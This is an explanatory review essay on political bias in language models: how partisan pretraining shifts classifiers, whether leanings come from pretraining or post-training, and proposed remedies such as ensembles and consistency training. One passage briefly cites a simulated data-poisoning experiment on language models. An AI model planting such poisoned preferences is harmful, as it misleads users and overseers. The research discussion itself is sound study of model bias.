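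Each side's models are slightly more accurate on the other side's outlets, but the gaps are six judgements in one case and twenty in the other, which could easily be due to chance. The ten outlets also account for only 829 of the 5,911 test articles.

The right-leaning models flagged fewer articles from left-leaning outlets than the left-leaning models did (465 against 477), so "stricter" is the wrong word for them even if the differences are real. Their higher accuracy on those outlets comes mostly from fewer false alarms. On right-leaning outlets, the two groups of models flagged almost the same number. Because the labels apply to claims rather than articles, a flagged CNN article may be one that corrects a politician's false statement.

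### Whether bias survives fine-tuning

The study assumes that what a model learns in pretraining still affects it after fine-tuning. Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, tested this assumption for social stereotypes, calling it the "bias transfer hypothesis". They found that reducing bias in a pretrained model may not improve its behaviour after fine-tuning, and that improving the fine-tuning data is more promising. But pretraining still had some influence, since changing how often certain words occurred together in the fine-tuning data had no useful effect on pretrained models.

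An earlier paper, *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020), offers more support for reducing a model's bias before training it on a new task. The researchers fine-tuned a model to reduce its bias on one or more tasks, then replaced its final classification layer and fine-tuned it on a new task without further bias correction. They report that this approach was effective in experiments that included hate-speech detection. The two papers don't directly contradict each other, since reducing bias during training on a labelled task may affect a later classifier more than changing the pretrained model in other ways.

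Feng and colleagues' results are compatible with limited transfer of political bias from pretraining to the classifiers. The left-leaning Reddit posts moved RoBERTa far on the political compass but raised its balanced accuracy on the ten-group hate-speech data by only 0.04 points. Training on the same tens of thousands of labelled examples probably made the classifiers much more alike. Some differences remained, especially in the right-Reddit model's false alarms and its misinformation score. The study doesn't compare the effects of partisan text and different labels, so it cannot show which matters more.

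A classifier can also treat left and right differently without any partisan pretraining. In *Toward Fairness in Misinformation Detection Algorithms*, Park, Ellezhuthil and colleagues (2022) trained several standard classifiers on hand-chosen features, such as sentence length, emotional words and swearing. Their dataset contained 102,000 articles from left-leaning and right-leaning outlets. Several of the classifiers showed political bias. The researchers reduced this bias while keeping accuracy high by changing some of the decisions closest to the boundary between "real" and "fake" in favour of the disadvantaged side.

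Those classifiers learned from ratings of whole outlets, so every article from one outlet had the same label. In a follow-up paper, *Misinformation Detection Algorithms and Fairness across Political Ideologies*, Park, Mergerson and colleagues (2023) had journalism researchers assess 1,000 articles individually. The outlet's rating predicted an article's credibility only slightly better than chance. The labels in the 2023 PolitiFact data also describe something other than the article itself. In both cases, errors in the labels might partly explain an apparent political bias.

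More recent work uses large models that can classify text from instructions. *PartisanLens* (2026) tests how well such models detect extremely partisan and conspiratorial narratives in European media coverage of immigration. The researchers also gave the models social and ideological profiles to see whether they could reproduce the judgements of different kinds of human annotators, and found both potential and limitations. Adding a profile to a prompt takes much less compute than further pretraining, but it tests whether a model can imitate a viewpoint, not whether the model's own leaning affects its mistakes when it isn't asked to take a side.

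### Two proposed remedies

Feng and colleagues suggest combining the partisan models instead of looking for a neutral one. Their "partisan ensemble" pools the predictions of models with different leanings. Its balanced accuracy on misinformation is 90.88%, compared with 88.61% for the best single partisan model and 88.80% for plain RoBERTa. On the two hate-speech datasets, it improves on the best partisan model by 1.4 and 1.7 points.

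Feng and colleagues attribute these gains to the range of political perspectives. But ensembles often improve accuracy whatever their members' politics. If three classifiers are each right 88% of the time and make their mistakes independently, a majority vote is right in

0.88³ + 3 × 0.88² × 0.12 ≈ 0.96

of cases. Real classifiers share many mistakes, so the gain is smaller, but it doesn't require any political difference. The obvious control would be an ensemble of several left-leaning models, or of several plain RoBERTa models from separate fine-tuning runs. The paper has no such comparison. It also gives only overall scores for the ensemble, with no results by target group or outlet, so there is no evidence that combining the models made the errors fairer. The ensemble costs more to run too, and Feng and colleagues note that people may have to settle disagreements between its members.

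Feng and colleagues also suggest choosing pretraining text to suit the task, which they call strategic pretraining. For example, to detect hate speech from white supremacists, a developer could further pretrain a model on posts from communities that criticise white supremacy. They did not test this. They point out that models trained on right-leaning text did better on New York Times articles, but the difference was small. Each right-leaning model judged 137 of 158 articles correctly, while the left-leaning models judged 136 and 132. The right-news model's results on hate against Christians are better evidence for the idea. Suitable text may also be hard to collect.

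*Modular Pluralism* (2024), by Feng and other colleagues, extends the ensemble idea by combining a large general-purpose model with several smaller ones, each trained on text from a particular community. The communities in the experiments represent political perspectives or cultures. The aim is "pluralistic alignment", making a model's answers reflect the views of different groups, rather than a more accurate classifier. This may suit chatbots, which can describe several views in one answer, better than moderation systems, which have to decide whether to remove a post.

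The large model's inner workings don't have to be public, because the smaller models supply it with text and don't change its parameters. Feng and colleagues report improvements across many models and datasets. Running the smaller models takes more computation, although the researchers argue that a few models with 7 billion parameters add little to what one with hundreds of billions already needs. Finding enough text to represent each community is a harder problem, especially for people who belong to more than one.

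## Whether political leaning comes from pretraining or later training

Feng et al. (2023) tested only whether partisan text can shift a model's political leaning, using further pretraining on text they had chosen. Researchers often cite the paper to explain why chatbots lean left, but its experiments don't show where existing models got their leaning. Partisan text could shift a model even if existing models did not get their leaning from their pretraining data. Post-training may also add a leaning or change the one a model already has.

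Later papers have drawn broader conclusions from the result, and they disagree about what it means. *The Hidden Bias* (2025) cites it to support the view that training data are the likely cause of current models' left-libertarian scores. *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (Xu, Santosh and colleagues, 2025) cites it as evidence that post-training changes a model's leaning relatively little. But the small shifts in the 2023 study came from further pretraining, not post-training.

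The study's comparison of existing models can't settle the question either. Feng and colleagues offer two explanations for why BERT and its relatives scored as more socially conservative than the GPT models. One is that the early models learned much of their language from BookCorpus, a collection of books, while newer ones learned mostly from web pages, which tend to be more liberal than older books. The other is the human feedback used in training GPT-3 and later models.

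The comparison cannot separate these explanations, because the models also differ in size and architecture. ChatGPT, GPT-4, Alpaca and the GPT-3 versions in the study had all received some post-training. Post-training cannot explain any real difference among BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2, because they had none. Someone could test the book explanation by pretraining one copy of a model on books and another on web pages.

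### The case for pretraining

The most direct evidence comes from *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* by Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025, revised 2026). They studied three families of open models, OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia, chosen because their training data barely overlap. They drew random samples of about 200,000 documents from most of the datasets and 500,000 from the largest, leaving out code, mathematics and non-English text. Two language models classified each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.

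| Dataset | Used for | Left-leaning documents per right-leaning one | Correlation with the model's stances |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Pile | Pretraining Pythia | 2.55 | 0.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Pretraining Falcon 2 | 2.27 | 0.88 |
| Dolma 3 | Pretraining OLMo 3 | 1.77 | 0.92 |
| Dolmino 3 | Last part of OLMo 3's pretraining | 1.66 | 0.91 |
| SFT mix | Post-training OLMo 3 on example answers | 6.28 | 0.96 |
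| DPO mix | Post-training OLMo 3 on preferences | 4.46 | 0.93 |

The post-training sets have the most uneven split between left and right, although they contain less political content. About 2.5% of their documents lean left or right, compared with 5.4% in the pretraining sets.

The ratios are approximate. On a test set of news articles, the classifier found 75% of the right-leaning articles but only 59% of the left-leaning ones, so the true imbalance may be larger. But nearly 95% of the pretraining documents are neutral, so misclassifying even a small share of them as political could change the ratios considerably. Ceron and colleagues also counted articles from news outlets with a known leaning, a check that needed no classifier. Left-leaning outlets supplied more articles in all three pretraining sets they checked.

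For the correlations, another model judged whether documents supported or opposed eight policies, such as an expanded welfare state or restrictive migration rules. With S supporting and O opposing documents, a dataset's stance on a policy is

(S − O) / (S + O),

which runs from -1 to 1. The models' stances came from 239 statements from voting advice websites, as in Weeber and colleagues' experiment. The researchers put each statement in six versions, including a negated and a reversed one, with 12 different instructions and 30 samples of each combination, which made 2,160 answers per statement.

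The correlation averaged 0.88 across all pairs of model and dataset. For the OLMo 3 base model, it was 0.91 to 0.92 before any post-training, and the later stages raised it only slightly. Ceron and colleagues conclude that models take on the political pattern of their data during pretraining.

Each correlation uses eight points, one per policy, so the uncertainty is large. The 95% interval for OLMo 3 and Dolmino 3 runs from 0.59 to 0.98, and Pythia's correlation is not statistically significant. A bigger problem is that the four pretraining sets correlate with one another at 0.96 on average, so Falcon 2 would probably match the Pile almost as well as it matches RefinedWeb, even though it wasn't trained on the Pile. The match therefore doesn't show that a model's leaning reflects its own data in particular. To show that, researchers would need a model pretrained on text with a clearly different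 political pattern. Ceron and colleagues describe the link as associative, not causal.

A correlation also doesn't measure how strong the stances are. If post-training made all of a model's stances five times stronger, their correlation with the data would stay the same. Post-training could therefore have had a large effect even though the correlation rose only from 0.91 to 0.96. The OLMo 3 versions' stances had the same direction but differed in strength, and the base model had no significant stance on two of the eight policies.

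Xu and colleagues searched five pretraining datasets for documents about 32 US Supreme Court cases, on subjects such as abortion and voting rights, and had Llama 3 70B rate how strongly each document supported the court's decision. They compared the average ratings with the answers of eight models and of surveyed Americans. The answers of two versions of OLMo correlated at 0.57 and 0.63 with the ratings for Dolma, their own pretraining data, and matched those ratings significantly better than they matched the survey.

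However, GPT-4o, whose training data are not public, also matched several of the datasets better than it matched the survey. Six of the eight models correlated significantly with the same three datasets, so this study too cannot show that models follow their own data in particular. All eight models had been through post-training, so the results don't show how they leaned before it. Xu and colleagues found no correlation with OLMo's post-training data, but one of those datasets had relevant documents for only 15 of the 32 cases and the other for only 10.

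### The case for post-training

Evidence for later training as a source of political leaning also dates from 2023. That year, Shibani Santurkar and colleagues compared models' answers with US opinion surveys in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* Xu and colleagues cite that paper for the finding that models express stronger political views after training on human preferences. David Rozado studied many models' political preferences in *The Political Preferences of LLMs* (2024). *Benchmarking Gender and Political Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) lists Santurkar's and Rozado's papers among studies that together suggest models lean further left after training to follow instructions.

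In the later *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, Rozado describes the same tendency but warns that it could be an artefact. Base models often write incoherent text or ignore the question, and this noise can pull scores towards the centre and hide a leaning.

Newer comparisons agree that the change is leftward. Faulborn and colleagues, whose measure corrects for models' tendency to agree with statements, found that the base versions of Falcon, LLaMA and Mistral scored near zero overall, while the versions trained to follow instructions all leaned left.

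Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, put policy questions from a large US election survey to base and post-trained versions of three newer models, and placed the answers on the same scale as those of voters. The change was to the left in every case:

| Model | Shift on the 2022 questions | Shift on the 2024 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 3.4 points | 3.0 points |
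| Falcon 3 | 2.9 points | 2.4 points |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.0 points | 1.6 points |

These are large shifts. On the 2022 questions, voters who call themselves strong Democrats average about -3.1, and the post-trained models average about -2.75. The base models were mostly within a point of voters who favour neither party, except Llama. It already scored -1.73 on the 2022 questions, between weak and strong Democrats, so some of its leaning seems to come from pretraining.

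A base model can also score near the centre because it isn't really answering the questions. In *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* (2025), an OLMo base model answered "no" to all 1,222 questions. Llama's 70-billion-parameter base model gave "yes" an average probability of 55%, with a standard deviation of only 9 points, so it barely distinguished between questions. The post-trained version had a similar average but a standard deviation of 41 points.

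Aldahoul and colleagues partly addressed this problem by swapping the order of "Support" and "Oppose". They dropped a Mistral model because its base version always chose whichever option came first. But a model that answered "Support" to everything would pass that check, and it would score near the centre if supporting was the liberal answer about as often as the conservative one. The three base models gave a nearly even mix of liberal and conservative answers, which could reflect moderate training data, a tendency to give the same answer regardless of the question, or both.

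The most striking contrast concerns countries rather than left and right. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, tested base and chat versions of seven models, three from Western companies and four from Chinese ones. They wrote 79 scenarios about disputes between two countries, such as one shooting down the other's aircraft, and filled in the names from 28 pairs of countries. Each model chose which country had acted more justifiably and, in a separate question, which had acted less justifiably. The main results use 31 scenarios in which models usually chose a different country when the question was reversed, as they should if the preference is real.

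The score is the log-odds of the two answers, log P(A) − log P(B), averaged over both orders of the countries. Zero means no preference. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 went from -0.15 in the base version to +2.91 in the chat version, or odds of about 18 to 1 in favour of China. In six of the seven families, the chat version moved in the direction associated with the developer's country or region. All three Western models became less favourable to China, and three of the four Chinese models became more favourable, the exception being 01.AI's Yi.

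The Qwen result is good evidence against the simplest pretraining explanation. Bladon and Bent say the base model learned mostly from Chinese text, yet it showed no significant preference for China. The chat version showed a strong preference on the same question, so the test can detect one.

The general pattern is much less certain. Six matches out of seven could easily be chance (p = 0.125), although a test that also counts the size of the shifts gives p = 0.032. Only Qwen ended up clearly in favour of China. GLM 4's base model was an exception, with a strong preference against China (-1.47) that almost disappeared in the chat version. Bladon and Bent suspect that this "base" version may already have been trained on instruction data. Mistral's base model gave almost no probability to either permitted answer, so its score means little.

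The results also depend on the forced choice. When Qwen's chat version could explain its reasoning first, its score fell to +0.84, and it chose China about as often as the other country. The models are small, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the scenarios leave out Taiwan, Xinjiang and other subjects on which Chinese models' preferences may be strongest. Bladon and Bent accept that base models may have leanings the test doesn't bring out. Their results also may not apply to left-right leanings, since a company or government may care more about how a chatbot describes its country than about what the chatbot says on taxes.

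Comparing a model's base and chat versions can show that post-training changed its political leaning, but not which part of post-training did so. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) investigated this in *Value Drifts*. They trained four Llama and Qwen base models separately on two sets of example answers and measured their stances on 11 topics during training. On immigration, a small Llama model became much more neutral after training on WildChat, a set of real conversations with ChatGPT. When trained instead on Alpaca, a set of machine-written tasks and answers, it became more supportive of immigration. Most of the change towards neutrality came in the first tenth of training.

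Training on preferences then changed the stances much less. Bhatia and colleagues explain that the preferred and rejected answers in ordinary preference data usually take similar positions, so the model can learn little from the difference. When they made pairs with opposing positions, preference training could change the model's stances. Like Feng and colleagues' experiment with pretraining text, this one changed the training data and measured the effect on the model's stances. The contrast in "the humans, not the data" is misleading because post-training also works through data.

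### How far the two cases conflict

Most of the results are compatible. Ceron and colleagues measured whether a model favours the same policies as its data, while Aldahoul and colleagues measured how far left its answers fall. A base model could have a weak leaning that follows its pretraining data, and post-training could then make that leaning stronger and more consistent. OLMo 3 fits this description and is the only model in Ceron and colleagues' study with data available from every stage.

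This would also explain why researchers disagree about whether base models lean at all. A weak leaning may show up in 2,160 answers to each statement but not in a single forced choice. Qwen's preference for China is harder to explain as amplification, because its base model showed no sign of that preference.

Pretraining can also affect post-training. Post-training often relies on a reward model, a separate model that scores possible answers, and developers usually build it from a pretrained model. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, compared ten reward models based on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. When scoring one-word answers to a prompt about the greatest thing ever, a Llama-based model scored forms of "Freedom" highest and a Gemma-based one scored forms of "Love" highest, although the same developer had trained both on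 the same preferences. The pattern held across many prompts, and the same difference appeared in the pretrained models. The study compared words about individual achievement with words about relationships, not left with right, but a political leaning could pass from pretraining into post-training in the same way.

Later training can also weaken the effects of pretraining. In the simulated poisoning experiment by Graf and colleagues, training on ordinary conversations removed most of a preference that the models had learned in pretraining. Nobody has yet pretrained otherwise identical models on politically different web-scale data and then given them the same post-training. That experiment would measure how much of an ordinary political leaning survives.

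### What each explanation implies for remedies

If pretraining data are the main cause, the obvious remedies are to document or rebalance them. Equalising left-leaning and right-leaning documents by deletion alone would mean removing about 40% of the left-leaning documents from Dolmino 3 and 61% from the Pile. Feng and colleagues warn that such filtering risks censorship and could exclude people from political participation. Someone would also have to decide which documents count as political and which opinions deserve equal space.

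Ceron and colleagues do not recommend an equal balance, which they think could mean giving space to views such as defences of Nazism. They want developers to publish what their training data contain, so that others can trace a model's behaviour back to the data. Xu and colleagues also call for independent audits. Documenting the data avoids the censorship problem but doesn't change the model.

Changing post-training takes far fewer resources than changing pretraining. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) used only about 1,000 prompts to train Qwen3-14B to treat the two political sides alike. They focused more on unequal treatment than on stated opinions. In their example, GPT-5.5 wrote a long criticism of Christianity but declined to make a blanket attack on Islam and offered a narrower critique.

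The training uses reinforcement learning, in which the model receives a reward for each answer. On half the prompts, the reward depends on how helpful the answer is. On the others it is

reward = balance score × helpfulness score.

Multiplying the scores gives a perfectly balanced refusal no reward. Without the balance score, a model could get a high reward by arguing for whichever side the prompt requested.

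Phan and colleagues then tested the model on matched topics, such as socialism and capitalism. Its score for even treatment rose from 20.9% to 61.5%, and its helpfulness score from 51.6% to 95.1%. The best commercial model on both measures, Grok 4.1 Fast, scored 47.4% and 87.6%. But Phan and colleagues trained their model using the same list of manipulation techniques that the test checks for, which gives it an advantage. The helpfulness score is also an average over all answers, so it can be high even if the model helps one side somewhat more than the other. In a separate test, the model's choices also placed more equal value on the lives of different groups of people after training.

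Developers' own evaluations are more favourable. OpenAI found almost no political bias in ChatGPT's real responses, while GPT-5.5, a later model, scored only 38% for even treatment in Phan and colleagues' test. But most real conversations are not about politics, and Phan and colleagues used only contentious prompts. Like Anthropic, they also compared answers in pairs, which can reveal unequal treatment that neither answer would show alone. All three evaluations test finished chatbots, so they can show whether a remedy works but not where the bias came from.

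Post-training can introduce a leaning as easily as it can reduce one, and the public can't inspect most companies' post-training data. Post-training also can't reduce the leaning of classifiers like those in the 2023 study, because RoBERTa is fine-tuned directly after pretraining. Developers of such classifiers have to change the pretraining text or the labelled examples, or combine several models, as Feng and colleagues did in their partisan ensemble.
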